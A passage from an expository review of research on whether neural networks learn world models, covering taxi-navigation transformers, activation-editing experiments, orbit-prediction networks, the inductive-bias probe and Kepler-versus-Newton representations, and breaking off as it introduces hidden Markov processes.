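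The random-walk network separated different places almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. Its score on this second test, called compression, was perfect when the researchers counted only the first turn after each route. Lowering the probability cutoff for counting a turn as allowed from 1 per cent to one in a million raised compression to 0.99. But distinction recall, which measures how well the network separates different places, fell to 0.11 because far too many turns then counted as allowed.

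The same tests gave very different results for Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random games contain every possible move, including bad ones that champions wouldn't make.

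### Flyovers and detours

To show what the low scores meant, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. Their program kept the true intersections and used true streets wherever it could. When a network made an illegal turn, the program added a street in that direction, choosing the one that made the most of the following turns legal. The random-walk network's map has streets labelled north-west that head east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

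To test whether occasional random mistakes could have produced the same tangled map, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled a street in about a fifth of them, the same share that the network had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

The researchers tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route network gave valid routes 99 per cent of the time without detours, 69 per cent when they randomly replaced one turn in a hundred, and 8 per cent when they replaced one in ten. The random-walk network gave valid routes 97 per cent of the time even when they replaced half its turns. This fell to 74 per cent when they replaced three-quarters at random, and to 51 per cent when each replacement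 was the legal turn the network had ranked lowest. MIT reported that detours made all the navigation networks fail, which overstates the result for the random-walk network.

### Moving the taxi from the inside

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave a direction in activation space that represents the intersection. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, for 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was correct on at least 90 per cent of visits.

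Vafa's group had already found that a probe could recover the position, so this result alone settles little. Beckmann and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the position. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the activations at layer 11 and added the direction representing the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network's top prediction became the turn that leads from the second intersection to the destination. That turn was never the top prediction without the edit, and it was the top prediction in 8 per cent of cases when they used the directions for random intersections.

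Across the whole map, the edit succeeded in more than half the cases for 94.0 per cent of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested, so the network uses its representation of position to choose turns. The edit succeeded at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections, but this figure is less informative because there were about six cases per intersection. Edits with random directions succeed 8 per cent of the time, so over six cases they would succeed at least once for about two intersections in five.

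### Where a turn leads

The directions for intersections also encode which turns are legal there. Passing these directions through the network's output step recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4 per cent of intersections. To have a street map, the network must also represent where each turn leads, because intersections with the same legal turns can lead to different places, as A and B do in the small town.

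The researchers tested this in two ways. In the *steering test*, they inserted the direction for one intersection into a prompt whose other contents they had replaced with averages. They then gave the network a turn and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. In the *probing test*, they fitted a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection from the network's activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of the fitting, even for turns the taxi did not take.

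A successful steering test is better evidence than a successful probe, because in the steering test the network itself computes the next intersection, as the rule T did for the robot vacuum. A probe may do part of this computation itself. The activations encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe for "north" might succeed partly by shifting the position one block north and picking the nearest intersection.

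However, a smaller network trained on the same walks did worse on the steering test late in training, even though its routes had improved a great deal. The correct intersection was in the top five for 59.3 per cent of streets a tenth of the way through training, but for only 32.2 per cent at the end. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the test becomes too artificial, because it supplies only one past position and the network normally uses several. They therefore treat success as evidence of a street map and failure as inconclusive. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence that the network represents streets is weaker than the evidence that it represents intersections.

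The network seems to update its position from recent positions instead of adding up all the turns from the origin. When the researchers erased the position information at all earlier moves, they could decode the current intersection only 14.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent. When they kept that information for the last six moves, they could decode it 91.7 per cent of the time.

### A compass pointing to the destination

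Reaching a destination takes more than knowing the legal turns. The network also represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this representation a *goal compass*. They grouped moments from many rides by this direction, averaged the activations in each group, and used the averages to define a plane in activation space. An activation's angle in this plane gives the direction of the destination with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

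When the researchers set the angle to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the plane, over 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent.

The network therefore seems to find its way by favouring legal turns that point towards the destination. Nothing in the study shows it comparing several whole routes before choosing a turn, as MuZero does. Its routes also wander, as the training routes did, and the researchers found one direction in its activations that controls how much they wander. Changing the activations along it cut the average successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest length, but the share of rides that stopped at their destination fell from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent.

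### Too many intersections for the space

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to how the network stores its map, rather than to a poor map. A 1,600-dimensional space has at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but the researchers identified directions for 4,516 intersections. Those directions mostly occupy an even smaller space, as 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of their variation. Storing more features than there are perpendicular directions is called *superposition*. It works if few features are active at once, but the features can interfere with each other.

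On average, an intersection's direction lies 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, and the cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67. If the signal for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 500, the reading for the neighbour is about 335, which leaves a margin of 165. If the signal weakens to 200, the margin shrinks to 66. Random variation adds roughly 50 to the typical reading, and with thousands of directions, a wrong intersection will occasionally have the highest reading.

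Many such errors do no immediate harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The researchers call this *affordance packing*, where an affordance is an action that a place allows. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91 per cent had directions closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Each average includes the intersection being compared, which somewhat inflates the figure for small groups. In the small town, A and B would have similar directions. Mistaking A for B is harmless for one turn, since both allow only "south". The next turn will be wrong only if the network hasn't corrected the mistake by then, and its record of recent positions can help it do so.

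### How the taxi gets lost

Rides in the training data typically start nine moves from their destination, whereas places paired at random are a median of 32 moves apart. Because the network wanders, the taxi can still be far from its destination after many moves. Moments when it has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go make up 0.1 per cent of rides like those in training and 5.4 per cent of rides between random pairs. More than half of the illegal turns happen at these moments.

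In this region, the position signal becomes much weaker. Changing only the destination in the prompt from near to far weakened the signal in 87 per cent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues can't say what purpose this serves. The table gives median values for harmless position errors and for two kinds that end in an illegal turn.

| Error | Strength of position signal | Cosine between wrong and true intersection | Shared legal turns |
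|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, soon corrected | 360 | 0.65 | all |
| Fatal slip | 244 | 0.38 | a third |
| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | none |

Fatal slips account for 25 per cent of illegal turns and full corruption for 29 per cent. In another 24 per cent, the true intersection still has the strongest signal, but weaker signals from wrong ones raise the probability of an illegal turn. A further 16 per cent occur late in long rides, when a separate signal to stop is active and the position is unusually noisy. Most of the rest occur because the program chooses turns at random according to the network's probabilities, and occasionally picks an illegal one that has a tiny probability.

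Interventions support this account. When the researchers weakened the position signal and added noise at moments when the network had the right position, it began to make illegal turns. When they removed the noise before fatal errors, the total probability of illegal turns fell by 80 per cent.

### The three tests again

As a more direct check, the researchers added the direction for the true intersection to the network's activations after every move and repeated the behavioural tests. In the detour test, they replaced three-quarters of the turns with whichever legal turn the network ranked lowest.

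| Test | Normal network | With the position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destinations reached despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(Vafa and colleagues had measured 51 per cent on the detour test, with a standard error of five percentage points.)

The edit removed about two-thirds of the routes with illegal turns, a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. A stronger edit might remove more, or some failures may have other causes. In a larger run of the detour test without reinforcement, the taxi stopped in the wrong place on about one ride in ten, which is a different failure from an illegal turn.

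Results on the compression test depended heavily on the distance to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and could decode the correct intersection where both routes ended in every pair. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.167 for those 61 or more moves away.

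Long continuations give the network many chances to fail. A typical continuation to the most distant destinations has 85 moves, so 30 of them require about 2,550 checks. If each check had an independent 1 in 2,550 chance of failing, nearly two-thirds of pairs would fail. A good score can also be misleading, because a network can give the same wrong continuations after both routes. Very early in its training, a smaller network scored 0.404, although fewer than 2 per cent of its routes stayed on the streets.

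### What is left of the first conclusion

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a system purely by the continuations a network allows. None of the networks meets that definition, including the random-walk network, even though it has a map inside it. A network that has the right map but uses the wrong part of it can still send a passenger down a street that doesn't exist.

The evidence doesn't show that this network's internal map is incoherent. The tangled drawing of that map depends on the assumption that illegal turns come from false streets. A network with a perfect map could also make illegal turns if it were mistaken about its location, and a program that has to explain its route by adding streets would then add flyovers. The control with mislabelled streets could not rule this out, because each mislabelling affects one turn, while a network that has lost track of its location may make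 several wrong turns in a row.

A system can meet the behavioural definition without meeting the internal one of Li and colleagues, and vice versa. The lookup table for noughts and crosses would pass any test of its continuations, but Li and colleagues reject it. The random-walk network fails the behavioural tests, even though it has a representation of position that it uses. Beckmann and colleagues propose studying *world modeling* as a group of abilities that can succeed or fail separately, such as representing streets, tracking a position and heading for a goal. They also argue that the network exploits the correspondence between its map and the city, as Shea requires. The position edit is good evidence that the network uses the places on its map, but the evidence that it uses the connections between them comes mainly from the steering test.

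### Different routes and a different objective

The first conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. The researchers' method of averages reliably decoded few intersections from these networks, and edits to the position seldom worked. The table compares five networks. The last two, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), are smaller, and one of them had an additional training objective.

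| Training | Intersections decoded | Position edits succeed | Next intersection from probe | Compass error | Routes without illegal turns | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
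| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, with next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap between the second and third networks. They have the same design, and counting repeated passes, the one trained on noisy shortest routes processed about 8.4 billion words of directions, compared with 4.7 billion for the one trained on random walks. The kind of route seems to matter more. A taxi on a shortest route never goes the wrong way, so the network gets no practice at recovering from a detour. The network can also do well by heading towards the destination, and both shortest-route networks have learned compass directions.

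But the low decoding figures partly reflect the method. In a separate comparison on the shortest-route network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the averages. The network holds the information in a form that the averages don't capture well. Editing the position with the probe's directions worked even less often than editing it with the averages, so being able to decode a map from this network doesn't show that the network uses it.

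Teoh and colleagues wanted a transformer's activations to summarise its situation better. A transformer can use all the earlier words for each prediction, so ordinary training doesn't require any one set of activations to contain everything that matters. Their method, *next-latent prediction*, adds a second, smaller network during training. This network receives the transformer's final activations h and the next word a, and predicts the activations h′ that follow. Training therefore favours activations for which some rule T satisfies T(h, a) = h′, much like the rule that moved the robot vacuum across its floor plan. The transformer is still trained to predict the next word, which makes h less likely to become the same everywhere.

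The researchers prove that if both predictions were perfect, h would contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. This is because h gives the probabilities of the next word, and h and that word together give the next h. Repeating these two steps gives the probabilities of every possible future. The second network is no longer needed after training.

In their own tests, the method raised the share of valid routes under detours from 85 to 95 per cent and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. Training a network to predict several words ahead worked equally well on detours, but not on compression. They limited these tests to destinations at most 50 moves away, to avoid confusing a poor map with poor long-range planning. On the original tests, Beckmann's group found much smaller gains, from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent on detours and from 0.523 to 0.556 on compression. The probe for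 streets improved much more, from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent. This fits the objective, because predicting the next state requires information about where each turn leads.

Both small networks gave better directions than the large one, although its map is about as accurate as theirs. They lost track of the position less often: the network trained only to predict the next word had the wrong intersection on 0.56 per cent of moves between distant places, and the one with next-latent prediction on 0.24 per cent, compared with 1.52 per cent for the large network. This supports the distinction between having a map and using it reliably. It doesn't show that smaller networks are better, because Teoh and colleagues trained theirs on the same walks six times, after finding that performance didn't level off in one pass, and the large network had only one pass.

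### Legal turns first, places later

Beckmann and colleagues also retrained the small network with ordinary next-word prediction and measured its abilities during training. They report a single run, so the order in which the abilities appeared may not hold in general.

| Training steps | Legal turns recovered | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Next intersection from probe | Routes without illegal turns |
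|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The network represented legal turns and the direction of the destination early, and precise positions later. This suggests that it first groups intersections by their legal turns and then separates the members of each group. In the small town, it would first group A and B as places where the car can only go south, and later distinguish them by where "south" leads. Grouping places this way already improves the prediction of the next turn, which could explain why training produces the groups before a map.

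In later work, Vafa and others argued that a network that tends to group states by their legal next moves may lack the underlying model. In this network, that tendency was strongest at 10,000 training steps and had weakened only slightly by the end, when almost every intersection was decodable. At 1,500 steps, the averaged activations for most intersections already gave the right legal turns, but nearly every route between distant places still contained an illegal turn. The routes became reliable only as the network learned to distinguish between intersections.

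## A network trained on planetary orbits

The taxi network was tested only on giving directions, the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the first taxi study, then tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on them. It predicted the positions almost perfectly but the forces badly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that a network trained with different inputs and a shorter memory does encode the force in its activations.

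### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two foci. To predict where a planet will be, his method needs the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. A planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

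F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity, the velocity changes its position, and repeating these two steps over short intervals traces out the ellipse.

A network could predict a planet's path perfectly without representing the planet's mass or the force on it. Suppose two planets orbit identical stars at the same distance and speed, and one planet is ten times as heavy as the other. Its star pulls on it ten times as hard, but it also takes ten times as much force to accelerate, so the two paths are the same (provided both planets are much lighter than their stars). The network would need mass and force to answer other questions, such as how hard the star pulls on each planet. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the study's motivation by saying that Newton's ideas "were able to generalize to new tasks".

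### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is very weak. They recorded each system as a list of 1,000 positions, at intervals of either a week or six months. The network had 109 million parameters and received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the sun), so each was about two million kilometres wide.

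The network learned to predict a planet's next position, and in new solar systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, when it was building on its own predictions, the error was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, continuing its training on a small set of examples of a new task. For each of the eight planets in our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on its orbit. They scaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit had a magnitude of one, which removes the masses from the problem. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the force should be an arrow of almost constant length that points at the sun, but the network's arrows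 were badly wrong.

For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true positions, velocities and masses, and predicted each force from the two labelled points with the most similar states. It predicted forces well even though it contained no law of gravity. Good predictions therefore required only giving similar answers for similar states, which the network did not do.

### Five formulas for gravity

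In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network on force magnitudes from about 10,000 solar systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas could combine the two masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

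| Sample | Recovered formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions. The formulas it found for the network's predictions in the second, third and fifth samples don't contain the distance.

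According to the appendix of Vafa and colleagues' paper, the five samples are different random points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The network therefore computed a single function, and the five formulas are better understood as five poor fits to that function, which no short formula describes. The table does not support the paper's conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

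The oracle also had an advantage in this experiment because it was given the planets' masses. The network couldn't infer them from the positions, since a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A physicist could use one such point to work out G m₁m₂ for that orbit, and then the force everywhere else on it. The network would have had to learn a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits during fine-tuning, which is a different skill from representing gravity. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure, because they played no part in the test on our own solar system.

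The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses should affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong, although it does make the force weaker with distance. They also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of five orbits and ten force values for each, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other points were poor. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so this small experiment is weak evidence about current models.

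### How a network fills in the gaps

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state. To test for a whole world model, Vafa and colleagues proposed the *inductive-bias probe*. Many rules can fit any small set of examples, and a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn certain ones. If a pretrained network has learned that only a system's state matters, the rules it learns from a small set of examples should depend only on that state.

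The researcher first postulates a state φ(x) for every input x, such as the Othello board that results from a list of moves. (Here φ is a function of the input, whereas in the robot vacuum example it was a function of the room itself.) The researcher then invents a small dataset D in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a copy of the network on it, and records the copy's predictions m̂_D(x) for other inputs. The researcher repeats this with many datasets, using a new copy for each. There is no correct label for a state that a dataset leaves out, so the probe compares the predictions for pairs of inputs instead of measuring their accuracy.

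If the labels are 0 or 1, two scores summarise the comparison. The first measures whether the copies *respect* state by treating inputs in the same state alike:

R-IB = P(m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)).

The second measures whether they *distinguish* states:

D-IB = 1 − P(m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

P is the share of cases, over all datasets and pairs of inputs, in which the two predictions agree.

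Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions and can go left, go right or stay. The four inputs are "stay" and "right, left", which end at position 1, and "right" and "right, stay", which end at position 2. Each dataset labels each position 0 or 1 at random, so there are four equally likely datasets. We fine-tune the network on only "stay" and "right". The table shows the predictions for the dataset that labels position 1 as 0 and position 2 as 1, and the scores over all four datasets.

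| What the fine-tuned network goes by | "stay" | "right, left" | "right" | "right, stay" | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network that uses only the first move fits both of its training examples in every dataset, so the flaw doesn't show up in its training error. It gives "right, left" the label for position 2, so its prediction agrees with the one for "stay", which is in the same state, only in the two datasets where both positions have the same label. Predictions for the other pair in the same state, "right" and "right, stay", always agree, so R-IB is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. Of the four pairs in different states, two always agree and two agree half the time, so D-IB is 0.25.

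A network that ignores its input gets a perfect R-IB, so both scores are needed. Even the network that bases its predictions on position gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because the two positions have the same label in half the datasets. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Planets need a version for continuous quantities. The state there consists of six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two masses. The researchers made 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the state, and measured how similar the fine-tuned copies' predictions were for each pair of inputs:

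I(x, x′) = −E[(m̂_D(x) − m̂_D(x′))²],

where E is the average over datasets. They then compared this with the same quantity for an oracle that received the state. The two hardly matched. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

### The line and the board

The researchers also applied the probe to a line with up to five positions and to Othello. They tested five network designs: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (a plain one and an LSTM), and the more recent Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a state from one step to the next. On the line, all five always gave a legal move as their top prediction. Their probe scores were high with few positions and fell as the number rose. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, the worst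 result of the five.

In Othello, at least 99 per cent of each network's top predictions were legal. For the probe, the researchers used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders. If the openings had contained different moves, a network could have appeared to use the board just by recognising which openings were rearrangements of the same moves. The table also shows how well the networks learned a new task, "majority", which was to report after every move whether there were more black or white discs. The untrained versions started fine-tuning from random weights.

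| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained | Majority, untrained | Majority, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

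Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. The scores are far from perfect, but pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the majority task, which depends entirely on the colours of the discs. Judged by the probe alone, pretraining made the transformer worse, because it left R-IB unchanged and lowered D-IB.

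The paper reports that networks with better probe scores also did better on majority and two similar tasks. It supports this with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the results and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but omits their signs. Calculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks gives the same magnitudes, but a higher ratio goes with worse results, contrary to the paper's claim. This is largely due to the untrained plain recurrent network, which has a ratio several times higher than any other and had some of the worst results. But even among the pretrained networks, the one with the highest ratio did worst on all three tasks. The probe may still measure something important, but this comparison doesn't show that it predicts how well a network will adapt.

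### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate by the true state, they may use a coarser one. Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, like intersections A and B in the small town, so a network trained on legal moves may treat such boards alike. Vafa and colleagues tested this by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest. D-IB was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five designs, both in Othello and on the line.

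In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. When a predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The networks seemed to recover "enough of" the board to determine the possible next moves.

The gap shows only a tendency to merge states, because a network that relied purely on legal moves would score zero on the first group. On the line, the gap also has a simpler explanation. The three inner positions allow the same moves, but they are also close together, while the pairs with different legal moves include the two ends. A network that gave similar labels to nearby positions would show the same kind of gap without representing legal moves.

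Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation based on how an Othello network is trained. At any given point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The researchers trained a transformer, then repeated the run and split each weight update into three parts. The first came from the next prediction, and the second came from later predictions, which can use the activations at the current move. The third arose because the network uses the same weights at every move, so anything it learns for one position is also computed at others.

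For each part, Rofin and colleagues measured how much it had pushed the network towards its final representation of a square. The next prediction contributed clearly to the squares that mattered for the next move, but its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts still contributed something to those squares. The total influence had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 19 for squares that mattered and 4 to 10 for those that didn't, and probes were less accurate on the squares that didn't matter. Training therefore pushed the network to represent the whole board, but less strongly for squares that were irrelevant at the time. Beckmann and colleagues examined the taxi network's nearly complete map and found that such grouping doesn't rule out a detailed model either.

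### What fine-tuning can miss

A network can contain a representation that fine-tuning does not use. Researchers had already read the board from Othello networks' activations with a linear probe, and editing it there had the expected effect. But a network with a hundred million weights to adjust can fit a hundred labelled examples in many ways, only some of which use the board. The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 10, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing states, whereas with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

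Vafa and colleagues reasonably answer that people want to adapt such networks to new tasks, so it matters how they behave when adapted. Their probe also has an advantage over a linear one because it depends only on whether two states are equal, so it gives the same result whether the discs are labelled "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". But it can't reveal how a network makes its original predictions. A commentator in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* made this point, and also objected to calling a network of 109 million parameters a "foundation model", a term usually reserved for very large networks that serve many purposes.

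The network may also have learned variables that are adequate for orbits but different from Newton's. The probe requires researchers to postulate a state, so a poor score shows only that the network does not use that state to extrapolate. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested one alternative, the legal moves in a game, but it has no counterpart in orbits. They did not test whether the orbit network had learned Kepler's ellipses.

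### Bins that are next to each other

Liu and colleagues first looked for the cause of the failure in the inputs. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Each bin had its own vector of 768 numbers, set at random before training, so the vectors did not initially encode that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the vectors in the trained network that Vafa's group had released, and the probe accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates. When they drew a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it became four blurred clouds of points.

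They then trained small transformers on simple oscillations to find out when a better map forms. If V is the number of bins, D the number of training positions, and R² the share of variation that the probe accounts for, their results fit

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for that takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins helped most, but it also makes the positions less precise.

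Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", since nobody can calculate a force without the distance. That is probably too strong. They probed only the vectors that enter the network, and later layers could turn these into something more accurate. The network must have had precise information about positions in some form to predict them so well. But a poor map would explain why fine-tuning failed where the oracle succeeded, because the oracle only had to find nearby points.

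The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions. These errors often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, much as the designers of Dreamer 4 corrupted past frames. On simulated orbits with a single planet, the network with plain coordinates and the right amount of noise made smaller errors than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of data. Without noise, it did worse than the network with bins when there was plenty of data.

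### Two positions or a hundred

Better inputs did not produce Newton's variables on their own. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to change how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, the current position and the previous one are enough to predict the next, if the interval Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at the origin, in units where Newton's law gives it an acceleration of 1. One time step ago, with Δt = 0.2, the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.040 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), a point on the circle.

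The researchers trained transformers that received either the last two positions or up to 100, then used linear probes to look for two sets of variables. The Newtonian set contained the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set contained the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector pointing toward the planet's closest approach to the star. The table gives the share of variation that the probes accounted for at the place in each network where they performed best.

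| Past positions available | Force variables | Ellipse variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it when its memory is long, and to calculate the gravitational pull at the current position when its memory is short. Networks with intermediate memories fell in between, and the ellipse variables became easier to read as the memory grew. This supports the objection that a network can predict orbits well using variables other than force.

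The contrast is less sharp than the names Kepler and Newton suggest, since each network also contains most of the information about the other set. More importantly, the two-position memory almost builds the answer into the task. In the worked example, the acceleration is the difference between the network's output and a straight-line continuation, divided by Δt². This is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so it is not surprising that a probe finds it inside the network. The lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the ICML conference credits "a few simple assumptions that match the structure of the physical world". A limit of exactly two positions is a specific assumption, and the researchers chose it because they knew the form of Newton's law. It still assumes less than some earlier work, such as a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered the law of gravitation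 from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

The new experiments also leave out mass. Every orbit had the same star and the planets had no masses, so the force depended only on position, and a network could represent it perfectly without a variable for m₁ or m₂. Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone. They did not alter the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit would change, fine-tune the network on forces, or apply the inductive-bias probe. It is therefore unknown whether their Newtonian network would have passed the tests that the first network failed.

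Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would work better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. On familiar orbits, the networks with longer memories predicted future positions more accurately. They attribute this to noise, which affects a force calculated from two points more than an ellipse fitted to many. Training for accurate predictions on such orbits is therefore unlikely to make a network with a long memory switch from fitting ellipses to calculating forces.

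## Small systems whose true variables are known

Kepler's variables and Newton's predict the same orbit, so a network that represents only one set may still be a good model of the planet's path. For some smaller systems, researchers can use mathematics to determine more precisely what a good predictor has to represent. They have used a pendulum, a simulated robot arm and machines with a hidden state to test whether networks recover the right variables and, in some cases, the rule for how those variables change.

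### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a digit chosen by tossing a coin. A reader who starts partway through can't tell the machine's position in this cycle, which is its hidden state. A system whose hidden state changes with fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols is a *hidden Markov process*. The reader can at best hold a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each hidden state.

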